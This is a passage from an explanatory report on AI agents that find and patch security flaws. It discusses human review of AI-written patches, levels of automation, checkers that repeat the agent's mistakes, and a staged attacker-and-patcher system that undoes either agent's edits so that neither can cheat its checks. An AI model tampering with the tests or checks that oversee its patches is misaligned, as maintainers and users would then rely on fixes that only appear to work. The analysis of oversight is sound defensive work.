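Google's Chrome team also divides the work between agents. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a system the team built on Gemini to search the browser's code, which found a flaw that had been there for more than 13 years. According to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), one agent writes candidate patches, a critic agent picks one, and other agents write tests for it before a developer reviews it. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. The newsletter notes that Google did not publish how many fixes were later withdrawn or broke something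 else, or how often the critic rejected patches.

Trail of Bits engineers work with maintainers in Patch the Planet, a project the company runs with OpenAI. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one of the project's pipelines, which searches for variants of old flaws. Two judges check whether each candidate is a false positive, and the pipeline then checks for duplicates. An engineer reviews every finding before a maintainer sees it, because the models produce many false positives. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had merged 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open.

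Those patches are 23% of the reported issues, compared with 12% for the reports in Anthropic's disclosure programme. Supplying patches and talking to maintainers first probably helped, although the projects were different. The figures also reflect the engineers' skill, so they can't show how good the agents' patches were before anyone corrected them. Since merged and open patches add up to exactly 679, either the tally leaves out rejected patches or there weren't any.

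### Levels of automation

The idea of automating some stages more than others is much older than language models. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can choose a separate level of automation for each. On the paper's ten-level scale for decisions, the person does everything at the lowest level. At a middle level, the system proposes one option and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the system decides and acts without consulting anyone.

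They advised designers to consider first how a given level would affect the people using the system, including their workload, skills and awareness of what is going on. Designers should then consider the system's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

CodeMender and Codex Security gather and analyse information almost entirely by themselves. They are near the middle of the scale for decisions because they propose a patch and wait for approval. Shahriar and colleagues use a simpler scale with four levels of autonomy, and these systems would be at the second-highest level. Their survey found that agents that defend software more often need human approval than agents that attack it.

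Approval is a weaker safeguard if people lose track of the problem while the system works on it. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and tended to have less work while the system functioned properly, but they performed worse and understood the situation less well when it failed. These problems were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

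A system that presents a finished patch is already past that point. The result suggests that reviewers might catch more mistakes if they saw the evidence about the cause and formed their own idea of the repair before seeing the patch. But in many such experiments, people supervise a simulated system in real time and have to take over quickly when it fails. Someone reviewing a patch can usually wait and run more tests, so the effect may be smaller. Nobody has tested it on CodeMender or Codex Security.

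### What an hour of review is worth

A team rarely has enough reviewers to check everything. It can rank the stages with the same estimate that applies to a developer's checking time, expressed per hour:

value per hour = p × d × L / c

Here p is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the chance that a check catches an error, L is the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c is the hours each check takes. The team should start with the stage that has the highest value and move to the next once it has checked all of that stage's outputs.

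The 6% and 40% in the table are based on real results. Outside firms rejected about 6% of Anthropic's findings, and about 40% of the patches by PatchBench's best agent that stopped the crash were still wrong. The other numbers in the table are invented.

| What the reviewer checks | p | d | L | c | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 6% | 75% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Patches | 40% | 75% | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
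| Patches, if errors are hard to spot | 40% | 10% | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Patches, if errors do little harm | 40% | 75% | 1 | 2 | 0.15 |
| Patches, if both are true | 40% | 10% | 1 | 2 | 0.02 |

An hour spent checking patches is worth about 17 times as much as an hour spent checking findings, even though each patch takes four times as long. Findings come first only when errors are hard to spot and also do little harm.

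If L is measured in hours of engineers' time, a value below 1 means that the check takes more time than it saves. With these numbers, the findings aren't worth checking by hand, though this depends heavily on where they come from. Of the 25 published reports from Anthropic's scanner on which curl's maintainers had reached a decision, 19 (76%) did not describe vulnerabilities. At that error rate, checking findings would have a value of 1.14, almost as high as checking patches.

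An early check also saves later work. If an agent writes a patch for a flaw that doesn't exist, a reviewer might spend two hours on it. Adding those two hours to the loss raises the value of checking findings from 0.09 to 0.27. Checking the diagnosis may be worth more. In 1Password's experiment, 31% of patches were clean with correct guidance and about 7% with wrong guidance. If a bad patch wastes ten hours, a wrong diagnosis adds about 2.4 wasted hours on average. If 20% of diagnoses are wrong and a half-hour review catches and corrects 75% of them, the value of that review is about 0.7, nearly eight times the original 0.09 for checking findings.

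Automatic tests make it less valuable for people to review the patches that pass. On PatchBench, about 43% of Codex's crash-stopping patches were bad, but only about 19% would still have been bad after fuzzing and unit tests. That drop lowers the value of human review from about 1.6 to 0.7, and the value probably falls further because the remaining mistakes are harder to see. Human review after good automatic testing saves time overall only if a missed error leads to well over ten hours of extra work, as a flaw that attackers exploit easily could.

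The chance of catching an error is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody sees the errors that reviewers miss. A team can measure it by mixing known bad patches into the review queue. In a similar test that Anthropic ran with its permission prompts, testers refused fewer of the planted commands as they saw more prompts, so a reviewer who works through hundreds of patches may become less effective too. If judging a complex patch takes as much understanding as writing one, as 1Password's researchers argue, the time might be better spent writing the patch.

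### The case for judging the whole agent

Users care little about which stage went well, as long as the flaw is gone and the program still works. An overseer could therefore judge the agent only by its final results, which is called an end-to-end check.

Stage checks can stop work that would have succeeded. In the cloud-repair tests by Clark and colleagues, a check that ended the run after every wrong diagnosis would have prevented about a fifth of Claude Code's successful repairs. The loss would be smaller if the check sent the agent back to try again. Some of those repairs may also have restored the service without removing a lasting weakness. Still, a team should know how much good work a check will block before making it compulsory.

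Separate stages also take effort to build and maintain. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test* (2026) compared a specialised agent that writes tests to reproduce bugs with a single agent that writes both the test and the fix. The single agent produced tests for at least as many bugs, without a drop in its rate of plausible fixes. In Anthropic's study of logic bugs, the simplest of four ways of using language models worked best. Both results are evidence against assuming that a more elaborate system will do better, though neither shows that stage checks are useless. Plausible fixes can also be incorrect, since an agent that misunderstands a bug could write a test and a fix that agree with each other and are both wrong.

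Errors can also arise between stages, where a check of each output may miss them. The AI Cyber Challenge team 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Even a correct and accepted patch protects Chrome users only after Google releases the update and they restart the browser. Checking only the patch can also leave out much of the work involved in a repair. When the security company Calif found a critical flaw in the programming language PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol, PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. Several companies spent two months helping with research and preparing protections, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026.

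End-to-end checks also have a weakness, because the true outcome may take a long time to appear. The gap in the plexus-utils fix lasted more than nine years. A team that waits for evidence that a patch has failed may learn of the failure through an attack. Even when the failure appears quickly, the team has to find out which stage caused it, as with the failed groupings in DARPA's competition.

A team could use both kinds of check, with end-to-end tests to decide whether a system is good enough and stage checks where its records show that errors begin. The end-to-end results would also show whether a stage check is worth running, because a useful one should improve them.

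### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose each check misses a share m of bad patches, and r is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. The chance that both checks miss a bad patch is:

P(both miss) = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose 40 of 100 patches are bad and each check misses 25% of the bad ones. One check leaves 10 bad patches. A second, independent check would reduce that to 2.5 on average, but about six would remain if the two checks' misses had a correlation of 0.5, and all 10 would remain if the correlation were 1.

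A checker that runs on the same model as the agent may well miss the agent's errors because it misreads the code in the same way. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed patches written by their own model were heavily overconfident and barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. Using a different model doesn't always solve the problem, because both models may rely on the same faulty reference, as 1Password's two graders did. CodeMender's documentation lists three models for customers to choose from, all versions of Gemini, though Google planned to add other companies' models later in 2026.

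The same model can be a more useful checker if it has to support its findings with a test that can be run. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' study, the attacker and the patcher both used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the attacker found new exploits in 41% of runs. A separate program ran each attack to see whether it worked, so the attacker didn't have to judge whether a patch looked right. But it could still overlook the same attack routes as the patcher.

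Using different kinds of tools can also make errors less correlated. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared Big Sleep, which uses a language model, with the fuzzer Fuzzilli. Google uses both to search Chrome's JavaScript engine for flaws. In six months, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Comparing reports tends to underestimate the overlap, so Groß also ran experiments, which put it at roughly 60%. By either estimate, each tool could find many flaws that the other could not. Although Groß studied finding flaws rather than checking patches, the results suggest that fuzzing a patch would catch some mistakes that a language model would miss when reading it. CodeMender uses both methods, while the original Aardvark did not rely on fuzzing.

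Setting up such tests is also getting faster. Trail of Bits reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber built a complete set of fuzzing tools for a widely reviewed C library in less than a day, which it estimates would have taken an expert two to three weeks. Its engineers also had Codex run several cryptographic libraries on the same tasks and compare their behaviour, which exposed several bugs. When two programs implement the same standard, one can serve as a partial reference for the other. Both may contain the same mistake, but this is less likely if they were developed separately.

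Some mistakes get past all these tools because nobody has written down what the program should do. Saxe (2026) argues in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs* that programs and their specifications never perfectly state what people want. If a specification doesn't state who may delete a project, two independent checkers can both approve a patch that lets the wrong person do it. This is a good reason to keep a person in charge of approval, provided they know what the software is for.

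### Staged repair against a single pass

Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between a staged repair system and an agent that writes a patch in one pass. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5 and received the same description of each of 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs.

In the staged system, P2Patch, an attacking agent first had to produce a working exploit. A patching agent then blocked it, and the attacker tried to break the patched program, for up to four rounds. The final patch had to block every successful attack. To prevent cheating, the system undid any change the attacker made to the program or the patcher made to the exploits.

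The researchers scored the final patches using hidden attacks they had written by hand. The project's official fix blocks some of these attacks but not others.

| | One pass | Staged |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attacks that the official fix also blocks | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Blocked attacks that get past the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Flaws for which the patch blocked every attack in the first row | 65 of 101 | 76 of 101 |
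| Average cost per flaw | $0.45 | $2.09 |

Against attacks that the official fix blocks, the staged system did better than the other method on 17 of the 101 flaws, worse on three, and the same on 81. It fully blocked those attacks for 11 more flaws and cost about $166 more in total, or about $15 per additional flaw, which is far less than the cost of two hours of an engineer's time.

Most of the gain came from the later rounds of attack on the patched program, which added 3.8 percentage points. Requiring a working exploit before the repair raised the first rate by 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Because of this requirement, the system wrote no patch and scored zero on two flaws for which the attacker never produced a working exploit. Human reviewers rejected its patch for a third flaw.

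The comparison is limited because the one-pass agent spent about a fifth as much as the other system, and it might have done better with several attempts and a way to choose between them. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small, older model, and a stronger one might leave fewer gaps for the attacker to find. Both systems received accurate descriptions of real flaws, so the experiment didn't test how well a stage check filters out false reports.

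The result also gives some support to end-to-end checks, because the most useful step was an attack on the finished program. P2Patch could use that attack because it sent each successful exploit back to the patching agent in time for the agent to revise the patch.
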